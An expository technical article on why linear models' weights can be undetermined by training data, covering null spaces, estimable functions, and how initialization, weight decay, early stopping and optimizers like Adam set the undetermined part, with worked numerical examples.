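# Non-identifiability in linear learning models and what it means for interpreting trained systems

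## What does it mean for data to leave a weight undetermined?

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the results. Credit scores, simple price formulas and the final layer of many neural networks have this form. Training sets the weights using examples whose right answers are known. Sometimes the examples determine every weight, but often many different sets of weights fit them equally well. Statisticians then call the weights non-identifiable. Training still gives every weight a definite value, so the ambiguity is not visible in the finished model.

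Undetermined weights matter to anyone who reads weights as a record of what a model learned. Suppose a model has a weight of 0.9 on one feature and 0.1 on another. If swapping the two weights would fit the same examples just as well, their values don't show that the first feature counts for more. For linear models, we can use algebra to work out exactly which weights, and which combinations of weights, the data determine.

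### The model and its training error

Suppose every input has p features, x1 to xp, and the model has weights w1 to wp. Its prediction is x1w1 + x2w2 + … + xpwp. An ordered list of numbers such as (x1, …, xp) is called a vector, and this sum is the dot product of the vectors x and w, written x·w. Two vectors are at right angles exactly when their dot product is zero.

The n training inputs form the rows of a table X with p columns. Then Xw is the list of all n predictions, and y = Xw means that the predictions equal the targets y, the right answers. Targets usually contain some noise, so no weights match them all. The training error is the sum of the squared differences between predictions and targets, and least squares means choosing the weights that minimize it. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one weight no longer lowers the error, which gives one equation per weight. Together these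 are the normal equations, XᵀXw = Xᵀy, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

That gives p equations for p unknown weights. They determine the weights only if none of the equations follows from the others.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, are equal in every training example. The target is 1 when both are 1, and 0 when both are 0. For example, a program that sorts news items might use one feature to record whether the word "Hong" occurs and the other to record whether "Kong" does.

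An item with neither word gets the prediction 0 whatever the weights are, so it doesn't constrain them. An item with both words gets the prediction w1 + w2, which should be 1. With m such items, both normal equations are m(w1 + w2) = m. The data therefore fix w1 + w2 at 1 but don't constrain w1 − w2. The weight vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all have zero training error, and their predictions differ only on items that contain one word without the other. More items with both words or neither wouldn't determine w1 − w2, because they would add no new equation.

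### Row space, null space and rank

In the example, moving the weights along (1, −1) adds to w1 what it takes from w2, and no training prediction changes, while moving them along (1, 1) changes the prediction for every item that contains the words. The same division exists for any training set. The row space consists of all directions you can build by adding and scaling the training inputs, and the null space consists of all directions at right angles to every training input. If h lies in the null space, replacing w with w + h changes the prediction on a training input x by x·h, which is zero.

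The rank of X is the number of independent directions in its row space. It equals the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a linear combination of the remaining rows. The null space has p − rank(X) independent directions. The example has two features and rank 1, so it has one free direction.

Every weight vector splits in exactly one way into a piece from each space. To find the split, take the point of the row space nearest to w; what remains of w then stands at right angles to the whole row space, and so belongs to the null space. The piece in the row space is the determined part of the weights, and the piece in the null space is the undetermined part. For two features that always agree, the determined part has the average of w1 and w2 in both places, and the undetermined part has half their difference, once with a plus and once with a minus:

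- (0.9, 0.1) = (0.5, 0.5) + (0.4, −0.4)
- (3, −2) = (0.5, 0.5) + (2.5, −2.5)

Both have the determined part (0.5, 0.5), as does every other weight vector that fits. *Projection matrices and the sweep operator* (2024) treats all weight vectors with the same determined part as a single point. On that view, these points make up the real parameter space of a linear model, and the individual weight vectors are only different labels for them.

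In each family, the shortest weight vector that fits is the one with no undetermined part, because, by Pythagoras, the squared length of w is the squared length of its determined part plus that of its undetermined part. This vector is called the minimum-norm solution, and the matrix that computes it from the targets is the pseudoinverse, written X⁺. In the example, X⁺y is (0.5, 0.5). The pseudoinverse also splits any w into its determined part, X⁺Xw, and its undetermined part, w − X⁺Xw. *A Unified Approach to Inference from Linear Models* (Rao, 1985) traces the idea to E. H. Moore, who defined such an inverse geometrically in 1920, and to Roger Penrose, who gave an equivalent algebraic definition in 1955.

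A weaker inverse G need only satisfy XGX = X, and different choices of G can lead to different least-squares solutions. The even split between "Hong" and "Kong" therefore comes from a preference for short vectors and isn't evidence that the two words matter equally. Whether training arrives at this split depends on the initial weights.

### Which combinations the data fix

Asking "is this weight determined?" is slightly too narrow, because in the example neither weight is determined and yet their sum is. The better question concerns combinations c·w, where c is any fixed vector. The choice c = (1, 0) picks out w1 alone, c = (1, 1) gives the sum, and a c equal to some new input gives the model's prediction on that input. The central result is short:

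**The value of c·w is the same for every weight vector that minimises the training error exactly when c lies in the row space.**

The proof first shows that all minimisers make the same training predictions. Suppose two weight vectors both reached the lowest training error but gave different predictions on some training example. The average of the two vectors would give the average of their predictions, so its prediction error on each example would be the average of theirs. The square of an average of two different numbers is smaller than the average of their squares, so the averaged weights would have a training error below the minimum, which is impossible. Any two minimisers therefore differ by a vector in the null space, and adding a null-space vector to a minimiser always gives another minimiser.

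If c lies in the row space, then c is a sum of scaled training inputs, and c·w is the sum of the training predictions scaled by the same factors. All minimisers make the same training predictions, so they all give the same value of c·w.

Suppose instead that c lies outside the row space. Split it as c = r + h, with r in the row space and h a non-zero vector in the null space. For any number t, the weights w + th fit exactly as well as w does. But c·(w + th) equals c·w plus t times the squared length of h, because r and h stand at right angles. As t varies, this runs through every real number. The data do not even narrow c·w to a range. ∎

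In the example, (1, 1) is a training input, so the sum w1 + w2 is fixed. The vector (1, 0), which picks out w1, splits into (0.5, 0.5), a multiple of the training input, and (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to it. Because the perpendicular piece is not zero, w1 can take any value, as long as w2 changes to keep the sum the same.

Statisticians call a combination that passes this test an estimable function. Gilmour (2020), in the lectures *Theory of Linear Models*, lists several equivalent conditions. One is the condition just proved. Another is that some weighted sum of the noisy targets equals c·w on average, which makes that sum an unbiased estimate of the combination. All combinations are estimable only when the rank equals the number of weights. Rao called a combination identifiable if any two weight vectors that give it different values must also give different predictions for some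 training example. He wrote that "it does not make sense to estimate nonidentifiable parametric functions". Gilmour notes that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, does produce estimates of them. This conflicts with Rao's statement less than it seems to, because the penalty adds a constraint that the data do not provide.

The condition depends only on the inputs, so we can work out which combinations of weights the data determine before seeing any targets.

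The weight on a feature is undetermined exactly when some null-space vector h has a non-zero entry for that feature. Rearranging Xh = 0 then gives that feature's column in X as a linear combination of the other columns. So a weight is determined when no linear combination of the other features reproduces its feature across the training set. *The Fundamental BLUE Equation in Linear Models Revisited* (Haslett, Isotalo and colleagues, 2024) extends this to groups of features. A group's joint contribution to the predictions can be separated from that of the remaining features when no linear combination of the group's columns equals a linear combination of the remaining columns, except where both are zero. The total contribution of "Hong" and "Kong" can therefore be determined even when neither word's own weight is.

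### The origin of the idea in the 1940s

Carl Friedrich Gauss, one of the inventors of least squares, showed that the method lacks a unique solution only when the problem itself is indeterminate, as Aldrich (1999) recounts in *Determinacy in the Linear Model*. This idea has two names, both from the twentieth century.

R. C. Bose introduced the term "estimable" in India while working on the design of experiments, where a badly arranged trial can make the effects of two treatments impossible to separate. Rao's paper *Generalisation of Markoff's theorem and tests of linear hypotheses* (1945) belongs to the same line of research on linear estimation.

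Economists met this problem when they tried to infer the behaviour of buyers and sellers from market prices and quantities, without being able to run experiments. Tjalling Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, divided inference into two steps: from the observations to the probability distribution behind them, and from that distribution to the parameters of economic behaviour. Sampling error arises in the first step. The second step, identification, can fail even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

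A slope can be undetermined even without repeated features, as an example from Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) shows. Two quantities are related by a straight line, but an observer measures both with error. If the true values and the errors are all normally distributed, lines with different slopes produce the same distribution of measurements, so no number of measurements recovers the slope. Identifiability is therefore a broader concept than membership in the row space, although in a linear model whose inputs are known exactly, it depends only on the row space.

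### How training data come to lack a direction

The simplest cause is a feature that never occurs in the training data. If no training item contains the word "Ulaanbaatar", its column in X is all zeros and its weight has no effect on any training prediction. More data from the same source will not help if that source never produces the word. If the word is merely rare, a larger sample will eventually include it, and one occurrence is enough to determine the weight, provided the data already determine the contribution of everything else in that item. The weight then depends on a single target, which may be noisy.

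Features that always occur together are a harder problem to fix, because each of them may be very common. Two identical columns, as in the running example, are the simplest case, but a column can also be the sum of others. Gilmour works through an experiment with two treatments in which the model has a baseline and one effect per treatment. Every observation has the baseline and exactly one of the treatments, so the baseline column equals the sum of the two treatment columns. If the average outcomes are 10 and 14, a baseline of 0 with effects of 10 and 14 fits the averages, as does a baseline of 10 with effects of 0 and 4, or a baseline of 24 with effects of −14 and −10. The data don't determine either effect by itself, but the difference between the two is 4 in every case. A feature that never varies causes the same problem. If every house in a data set has three rooms, no one can separate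 the value of a room from the baseline price.

Such a dependence is easy to miss, as a recent case from AI shows. Some AI agents store written memories and retrieve a few for each task, and their developers want to know which memories help. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, treats the agent's log as a regression. In the simplest version, the expected success of an episode is a baseline plus the values of the memories retrieved. If an agent has four memories and retrieves each possible pair once, the six episodes do not determine the four values and the baseline, even though there are more episodes than unknowns. Every episode retrieves exactly two memories, so adding any amount to all four values and subtracting twice that amount from the baseline changes no prediction.

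Behnam proves that the same holds for any fixed number of memories per episode, however long the log grows, and also when memories have joint effects. Across 55 configurations of fourteen standard benchmarks, no memory value was determined. In the small example, adding a single episode that retrieves one memory, or three, removes the ambiguity. On a shared store built from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, more varied retrieval raised the determined fraction of memories from 0.001 to 0.797 but lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. In the running example, one item with "Hong" and no "Kong" would likewise remove the ambiguity, but the source has to contain such an item.

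The last cause is having more features than examples. Each example adds at most one to the rank, so n examples leave at least p − n free directions for p weights, even when every feature occurs and no two coincide. For example, with three features and the two inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), adding 1 to the first two weights and subtracting 1 from the third changes neither prediction, so the data determine no single weight. They do determine the difference w1 − w2, because subtracting the second input from the first gives (1, −1, 0). A third input (1, 1, 0) would determine all three weights.

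More data of the same kind fixes this shortage as long as the new inputs keep pointing in new directions. A third input (1, 1, 2) would add nothing because it is the sum of the first two. Behnam finds the same shortage in the memory benchmarks where each question has its own private set of memories. A question asked once determines at most one of their values, and asking it again can help only if the agent retrieves different memories.

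### Near dependence

Real features are more often nearly dependent than exactly dependent. Suppose 99 items contain both "Hong" and "Kong" and one item contains only "Hong", perhaps as a surname. The rank is now 2, and the null space contains only the zero vector. Least squares sets w1 equal to the target of the one odd item, and w1 + w2 equal to the average target of the other 99. If each target carries independent noise of typical size 0.1, the sum of the weights has a typical error of about 0.01 and their difference has one of about 0.2, twenty times as large. Both the sum and the difference are identifiable, but only the sum is estimated precisely.

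The general rule uses singular values. For any X, one can choose p perpendicular directions in weight space along which the estimation errors are uncorrelated. The singular value of a direction is how far the list of training predictions moves when the weights move one unit along it. The typical error along that direction is the size of the noise divided by the singular value. In the example with 100 items, the singular values are about 14.1 and 0.7. A direction with a singular value of zero lies in the null space, and even perfectly precise targets can't determine the weights along it.

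With near dependence, a hundred times as many items in the same proportions therefore cuts the error in w1 − w2 tenfold, whereas with exact dependence the error stays unlimited however much data is added. Computer rounding turns exact zeros into tiny numbers, so telling the two cases apart requires a chosen threshold. Behnam counts a value as determined when the part of c in the null space is at most a hundred-millionth of c's length. Training by small steps blurs the distinction further, because the model learns slowly along directions with small singular values, and its weights along those directions may still be close to their starting values when training stops.

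## What sets the weights that the data leave undetermined?

Every weight starts with a value, usually zero or a small random number. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes only the part of the weight vector that the data determine, so the undetermined part keeps its initial value. We can prove this from the form of a single training step.

### One step of gradient descent

The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the training error rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. For one example with input x and target y, the squared error is (x·w − y)², and its gradient is 2(x·w − y)x. This is the training input itself, multiplied by twice the prediction error. The gradient for the whole training set is the sum of these terms. If the step size η absorbs the factor 2, one step is

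w ← w − ηXᵀ(Xw − y).

Here Xw − y is the list of prediction errors, and multiplying it by Xᵀ gives the sum of the training inputs, each scaled by its error. Every step is therefore a sum of scaled training inputs, so it lies in the row space.

Any direction h in the null space is orthogonal to every training input, so no step changes h·w, whatever the step size. The undetermined part of the weights therefore keeps its initial value throughout training.

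DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, reach this conclusion without computing the gradient. The training error does not change when the weights move in a null-space direction, so the gradient has no component in any of those directions.

In the news-sorting example, every step adds the same amount to the weights of "Hong" and "Kong", because the two features are equal in every item. The difference w1 − w2 therefore keeps its initial value. If no item contains "Ulaanbaatar", the weight of that word also keeps its initial value.

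### Where training ends

The determined part does move, and with small enough steps it settles at X⁺y, the minimum-norm solution. To see why, note that X⁺y satisfies the normal equations, so XᵀX(X⁺y) = Xᵀy. Substituting this into the update gives

w − X⁺y ← (w − X⁺y) − ηXᵀX(w − X⁺y).

Along a direction with singular value σ, each step multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − ησ². If η is positive and less than 2 divided by the square of the largest singular value, this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every direction in the row space, and the gap shrinks to zero. In the null space σ is zero, the factor is 1, and nothing changes. Together these give the result:

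**final weights = undetermined part of the initial weights + X⁺y**

DeVore and colleagues state this formula for models with more weights than examples, as does *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (Neal, Mittal and colleagues, 2018). The derivation above doesn't need that condition. If noise in the targets rules out a perfect fit, training ends at a least-squares solution, and the part of it that the data leave undetermined still comes from the initial weights.

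The table shows two training runs with a step size of 0.25 on a single item that contains both words and has a target of 1.

| Step | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (3, −1) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (2.75, −1.25) |
| 2 | (0.375, 0.375) | (2.625, −1.375) |
| 3 | (0.4375, 0.4375) | (2.5625, −1.4375) |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, −1.5) |

Both runs end with a perfect fit. In the second model, "Hong" has a large positive weight and "Kong" a large negative one, although nothing in the training data distinguishes the two words. The weights differ by 4, as they did before the first training step.

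The initial weights can also determine numbers that look like ordinary estimates. In the experiment with two treatments, whose average outcomes were 10 and 14, the conserved quantity is the baseline minus the sum of the two effects. Training from zero gives a baseline of 8 and effects of 2 and 6. If an engineer instead starts the baseline at the overall average of 12, a sensible way to speed up training, and leaves the effects at zero, training gives a baseline of 12 and effects of −2 and 2. The two models make the same predictions for every patient who received exactly one treatment, even though both treatments appear helpful in the first model and one appears harmful in the second.

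The formula describes the limit of training, which can take many steps to approach. Benson, Damle and Townsend (2020) show in *Over-Parametrized Neural Networks as Under-Determined Linear Systems* that with the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − 2/(1 + κ²), where κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one. For the 100 news items, one of which contains "Hong" without "Kong", κ² is about 398, so the slowest part of the error takes about 140 steps to halve. Without that item, training would never change the difference between the two weights.

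Benson and colleagues also trained linear models on data from 97 prostate-cancer patients, using 19,400 fixed random features. Gradient descent took tens of thousands of steps to converge with one type of feature and more than a million with another, and it had not converged after 10 million with a third.

### The nearest weights that fit

Gradient descent ends at the weight vector closest to its starting point among all those that fit the data equally well. The displacement from the starting weights to the final weights lies in the row space. Any other solution differs from the final weights by a null-space vector h, which is perpendicular to that displacement. By Pythagoras, the other solution's squared distance from the start is the squared length of the displacement plus the squared length of h, so it is further away. For example, gradient descent starting from (3, −1) reaches the solution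 (2.5, −1.5), which is 0.71 away, while the even split (0.5, 0.5) is 2.92 away.

Training from zero gives the minimum-norm solution because the solution closest to zero is also the shortest. DeVore and colleagues point out that, from any other start, the distance between the final weights and the minimum-norm solution is the length of the part of the initial weights that the data leave undetermined.

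"Closest" here refers to ordinary distance in weight space, which depends on the units of the features. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of w1 + 2w2 = 1, which arises when one feature is always twice the other. The solution closest to zero is (0.2, 0.4). The second feature contributes 0.8 of the prediction and the first only 0.2, although both carry the same information. Halving the second feature's values, say by changing its units, would make the contributions equal. Zhao also proves a more general version, in which other training rules end at the solution closest by a different measure of distance.

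Because training never changes the undetermined part of the weights, it can't remove noise added there. Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues tested this in *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) by fitting a polynomial of degree 30 to nine points on a sine curve. The polynomial has 31 coefficients, so the data left at least 22 directions undetermined. Every 4,000 steps they added random noise to all the coefficients and then let gradient descent continue. Each time, gradient descent corrected the determined part and the training error returned to zero, but the noise in the undetermined directions accumulated. As they had predicted, this noise grew like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of the number of disturbances, and the error on new points rose.

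### Random batches and other losses

Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one randomly chosen example or a small batch. Each step is a multiple of one training input or a weighted sum of a few, so it lies in the row space. Poggio and colleagues prove that gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent both reach the minimum-norm solution from a zero start when the training inputs are linearly independent. If the targets are too noisy for an exact fit, stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size keeps changing the weights, but only in the part that the data determine. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, also does not change the solution in least squares.

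The argument holds for any loss that is a differentiable function ℓ of the prediction x·w. By the chain rule, the gradient on an example is ℓ′(x·w)x, which is a multiple of the training input, as with squared error. Training therefore leaves the undetermined part of the weights unchanged, and the choice of loss affects only the final value of the determined part. The argument doesn't cover weight decay, which acts on the weights directly, or optimizers such as Adam, which give each weight its own step size.

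### Logistic loss on separable data

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss. Each label y is 1 or −1, and the loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−y x·w)). The loss falls towards zero as the prediction x·w grows with the same sign as y, but never reaches zero.

Suppose the data are separable, which means that some weight vector gives every training example a prediction with the correct sign. Doubling that vector lowers the loss, and doubling it again lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimise it. Soudry and colleagues prove that, from any start and with small enough steps, the weights after t steps are

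w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution: the shortest vector for which y x·w is at least 1 on every example. It places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. It is also a sum of scaled training inputs, so it lies in the row space.

The determined part therefore grows without limit while the undetermined part keeps its initial length, so the undetermined part's share of the whole weight vector shrinks to zero. This is why Soudry and colleagues describe the final direction as independent of the initial weights, unlike in least squares. However, the share shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/log t.

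For example, suppose the item with both words has the label 1, training starts at (3, −1) and the step size is 1. The undetermined part of the weights stays at (2, −2), and their sum grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of steps.

| Steps | Weights | Length of the undetermined part relative to the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −1) | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | (5.80, 1.80) | 0.47 |
| 1,000,000 | (9.25, 5.25) | 0.27 |
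| 1,000,000,000 | (12.71, 8.71) | 0.18 |

The second weight turns positive after 24 steps, whereas with squared error it ends at −1.5. But after a billion steps, the first weight is still almost one and a half times the second. Bringing the two within ten percent of each other would take about 10³⁶ steps.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, confirm that this isn't specific to the logistic loss. For linear models trained with a fixed step size, they show that losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, converge at a rate of 1/log t, which is the best rate within a large family of losses.

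Soudry and colleagues saw similarly slow growth in a convolutional network trained to classify small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, but the length of the last layer's weight vector only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. If the inputs to that layer had stayed fixed, the part of its initial weights that the data leave undetermined would have kept about half its share of the vector's length.

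Some of the directions that the data determine also depend on the initial weights. An example's gradient shrinks as the model classifies it more confidently. For examples further from the boundary than the nearest ones, it shrinks so fast that their total contribution over training is finite. If only these examples have a component along a direction, the weights along it settle at a finite value that depends partly on the initial weights.

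When no weight vector separates the classes, the logistic loss normally reaches its minimum at finite weights. Gradient descent then converges to the minimiser closest to its starting point, as it does for squared error.

### A free direction built into softmax

In the examples above, the free directions come from gaps in the training inputs, and suitable new inputs would remove them. Softmax classifiers have free directions that no input can remove. A softmax classifier with K classes has one weight vector per class, w₁ to w_K, and gives class k the probability

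p_k = exp(w_k·x) / (exp(w₁·x) + … + exp(w_K·x)).

In a softmax classifier, adding the same vector v to every class's weights multiplies the numerator and denominator of each class probability by exp(v·x). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input x and depend only on the differences between the classes' weight vectors.

Plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the class vectors w_k. The usual loss, which Soudry and colleagues analyse, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For one example x, its gradient with respect to w_k is (p_k − 1)x if k is the correct class and p_k x otherwise, where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. Adding these gradients over all classes gives (p₁ + … + p_K − 1)x, which is zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

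For example, a model might have three classes, a single feature equal to 1, and initial weights of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. If the first class is correct, one step of size 1 changes the weights to about 0.940, −0.342 and 0.002. Both sets of weights add up to 0.6, and further steps won't change that sum.

The growth on separable data doesn't affect this sum. Soudry and colleagues show that each class vector grows as a fixed vector times log t, plus a bounded remainder, and that the fixed vectors have the smallest total squared length that separates the classes. They must add up to zero, because otherwise subtracting their average from each would reduce that total without changing the differences between them. The initial sum therefore stays in the bounded remainder.

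So each class's weight vector contains an arbitrary component shared by all the classes. Subtracting the average class vector from each one removes this component without changing any probability. The component is small when there are many classes and their weights are initialized independently at random. For 50,000 classes, the entries of the average vector are typically about 1/224 the size of a single class's initial weights.

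### The Bayesian parallel

In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution describes which weights are plausible before seeing the data. The posterior distribution is the prior multiplied by the likelihood (the probability of the observed targets under each set of weights) and rescaled. Suppose the prior treats the weights as independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and the same standard deviation. This Gaussian distribution has the same shape in every direction, so the determined and undetermined parts of the weight vector are independent of each other.

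The likelihood depends on the weights only through the training predictions, and so only on the determined part. The posterior distribution of the undetermined part is therefore the same as its prior distribution. This holds for any number of examples and any amount of noise, as long as the null space remains.

If the targets contain no noise, the data fix the determined part at X⁺y. Drawing a weight vector from the prior and replacing its determined part with X⁺y then gives a sample from the posterior. Gradient descent from a random Gaussian start does the same, according to the formula for the final weights. Each seed therefore yields one sample from the posterior, and a zero start yields the posterior mean.

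When the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, the trained weight of "Hong" has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71 across seeds. The weight of "Kong" is always 1 minus the weight of "Hong". The weight of the unseen word "Ulaanbaatar" keeps its initial standard deviation of 1. Predictions on new inputs therefore also vary across seeds. Neal and colleagues derive how much of the variance in these predictions comes from the initial weights, and without noise this part equals the Bayesian posterior variance.

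The match between trained models and posterior samples depends on the initial weights having equal standard deviations. Suppose the first weight starts with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with 1. A Bayesian with that prior who learns that the weights add up to 1 would have posterior means of 0.8 and 0.2. Gradient descent still moves both weights by equal amounts, so their averages over many seeds are 0.5 and 0.5. Even when the match holds, the prior may not describe anyone's beliefs about the weights, because engineers choose the spread of the initial weights to make training stable.

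When the targets are noisy, the trained models no longer match the posterior in the part of the weights that the data determine. Training to convergence gives every seed the same value for this part, X⁺y, but the posterior is spread out there too, because the noise leaves some doubt about it. The spread across models that differ only in their seeds therefore understates the uncertainty. One can draw correct samples by adding fresh random noise to the targets for each seed and penalising the distance between the weights and that seed's initial weights. The noise and the prior set the strength of the penalty.

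## How do weight decay, early stopping and the optimizer change the result?

Plain gradient descent, run to convergence, leaves the undetermined part of the weights at its initial value, but engineers rarely train that way. They usually add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step and so erases that initial value. They also usually stop before the error has settled, which leaves the weights closer to where they started, and use an optimizer that gives each weight its own step size. Some of these optimizers make the undetermined part nonzero even when all the weights start at zero. None of these methods makes the data determine this part of the weights.

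### Weight decay

With weight decay of strength λ, one training step is

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηXᵀ(Xw − y).

The last term lies in the row space, as before, so only the factor in front of w changes the weights along null-space directions. Each step therefore multiplies the undetermined part by 1 − ηλ. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.01, this factor is 0.999, which leaves 37% of the undetermined part after 1,000 steps and about 0.005% after 10,000. If the step size varies, the fraction left is roughly exp(−λ × the sum of all step sizes), so most of the undetermined part of the random starting weights can remain after a short run with weak decay.

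The determined part settles where the decay balances the gradient. Setting the change in one step to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. This is ridge regression, which minimises the training error plus λ times the squared length of w. Along a direction with singular value σ, it multiplies the least-squares value by σ²/(σ² + λ). In the null space σ is zero, and so is the result.

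The earlier training run on one item with both "Hong" and "Kong" went from (3, −1) to (2.5, −1.5). With a weight decay of 0.01, it ends at about (0.4975, 0.4975), as does a run from any other start. This agreement comes from the penalty and isn't evidence that the data determine the two weights. If the penalty were four times as strong on the second weight as on the first, every start would lead to roughly (0.8, 0.2) on the same data. If it pulled the weights towards a reference vector instead of zero, the model would end up with that vector's component in the direction the data don't determine.

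Weight decay shrinks the weight of the unseen word "Ulaanbaatar" to zero. The weight of a word that thousands of items show to be irrelevant also goes to zero, so you can't tell from the finished weights whether a word was unseen or shown to be irrelevant.

Weight decay also shrinks combinations of weights that the data determine only poorly. In the set of 100 news items where one contains "Hong" without "Kong", a decay of 0.5 keeps 99.7% of the least-squares value along the well-measured direction, which is close to the sum of the two weights. It keeps only half along the poorly measured direction, which is close to their difference.

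### Squared and absolute-value penalties

Another common penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Least squares with this penalty is called the lasso, and it tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

In the running example, where the weights fit if w1 + w2 = 1, the squared penalty has a single minimum at (0.5, 0.5). The absolute-value penalty has the same minimum value, 1, at every point from (1, 0) to (0, 1). It rules out (3, −2), where it equals 5, but doesn't choose between the two words.

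The initial weights therefore matter again. At each step, a weak absolute-value penalty moves every non-zero weight towards zero by the same small amount. If both weights start at zero, they rise together to about (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (3, −1), fitting the data first brings them close to (2.5, −1.5). The penalty then lowers the first weight and raises the second until the second reaches zero, and training ends near (1, 0). A start at (−1, 3) would have ended near (0, 1), so the result near (1, 0) is not evidence that only "Hong" matters.

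The tie disappears when the features differ in scale. Suppose the second feature is always twice the first and fitting the data requires w1 + 2w2 = 5. The squared penalty is then smallest at (1, 2). The absolute-value penalty is smallest at (0, 2.5), because a unit of weight on the second feature contributes twice as much to the prediction.

### Early stopping

Without weight decay, the gap along a direction shrinks by the factor 1 − ηs per step, where s = σ² is an eigenvalue of XᵀX. After k steps, the component of the weights along that direction is

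(1 − ηs)ᵏ × initial value + (1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ) × least-squares value.

This is a weighted average of the starting value and the value that best fits the data. When ηs is small, the weight on the starting value is about exp(−ηsk).

With a step size of 0.1, the share of the initial weights that remains along a direction with eigenvalue 1 drops below 1% after 44 steps. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, it is still 37% after 10,000 steps and takes about 46,000 steps to drop below 1%. A model stopped at 10,000 steps therefore still depends on its initial weights along the second direction, even though the data determine the weights in both.

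When two features are nearly dependent, the Hessian of the loss has a small eigenvalue along the difference of their weights, so the initial split of weight between them, set by the random seed, persists for a long time in training. As a rule of thumb, after k steps at learning rate η, the weights are still close to their starting values along directions with eigenvalues well below 1/(ηk).

### The link to ridge regression

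Early stopping from a zero start and ridge regression both shrink the least-squares solution, most strongly in the directions with small eigenvalues. In a direction with eigenvalue s, ridge with penalty λ keeps the fraction s/(s + λ) of the solution. Early stopping keeps about 1 − exp(−ts), where the training time t = ηk is the step size times the number of steps. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) matches the two by setting λ = 1/t.

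| Eigenvalue relative to λ | Kept by ridge | Kept by early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.995% |

No choice of λ makes the two columns equal for all eigenvalues. But Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights, at every stopping time and for any set of features. If the true weights have no preferred direction and each method has its best setting, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. They also showed that the weights after each step of gradient descent from zero exactly solve a least-squares problem with a squared penalty, which is heavier on directions with small eigenvalues and weakens as training continues.

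Later work favours early stopping more strongly. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods' prediction errors on new data when the true relation is linear with noise. Under fairly standard assumptions about the features, the error of early-stopped gradient descent is never more than a constant factor larger than ridge's. Ridge's error, even with the best possible penalty, can be larger than early stopping's by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size. A likely reason, shown in the last row of the table, is that a ridge penalty strong enough to suppress the noisy directions also noticeably shrinks the well-measured ones, which early stopping leaves almost unchanged.

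Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar weights, though. Wu and colleagues cite a result that, for smooth convex losses, the two methods give weight vectors whose directions differ by at most 45 degrees. That is the angle between (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so the bound alone would allow one method to put all the weight on "Hong" while the other split it evenly.

All these comparisons assume that the weights start at zero, which is the assumption that matters for undetermined weights. From any other start, early stopping resembles a ridge penalty on the distance from the initial weights. It leaves the undetermined part of the weights at its initial value, whereas ordinary ridge sets that part to zero.

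### Optimizers that rescale each weight

Adam, a default choice for training neural networks, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. A crude approximation of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

In the earlier example, the second feature is always twice the first and the data require w1 + 2w2 = 5. The gradient is always a multiple of the training input (1, 2), so gradient descent starting from zero moves in the direction (1, 2) and stops at the weights w1 = 1, w2 = 2, where the equation holds. From the same start, the sign rule moves in the direction (1, 1). If its steps shrink enough for it to settle, it stops at w1 = w2 = 5/3.

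Both solutions fit perfectly. Splitting the second one gives

(5/3, 5/3) = (1, 2) + (2/3, −1/3),

and the last vector is at right angles to the training input. The start had no undetermined part, and the final weights have one. It comes entirely from the update rule, so a model trained from zero with such a rule need not end at the minimum-norm solution.

Adam itself does the same here. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved it for Adam and for AdaGrad and RMSProp, two older optimizers that also rescale each weight. Their condition is that some solution of Xw = y has entries of equal size, with the same signs as the entries of Xᵀy. If it exists, all three optimizers converge to it from a zero start. The proof follows the first step: every gradient is then a multiple of Xᵀy, so dividing each entry by its own past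 size leaves only the signs. (The proof omits the tiny constant that these optimizers add to avoid dividing by zero.)

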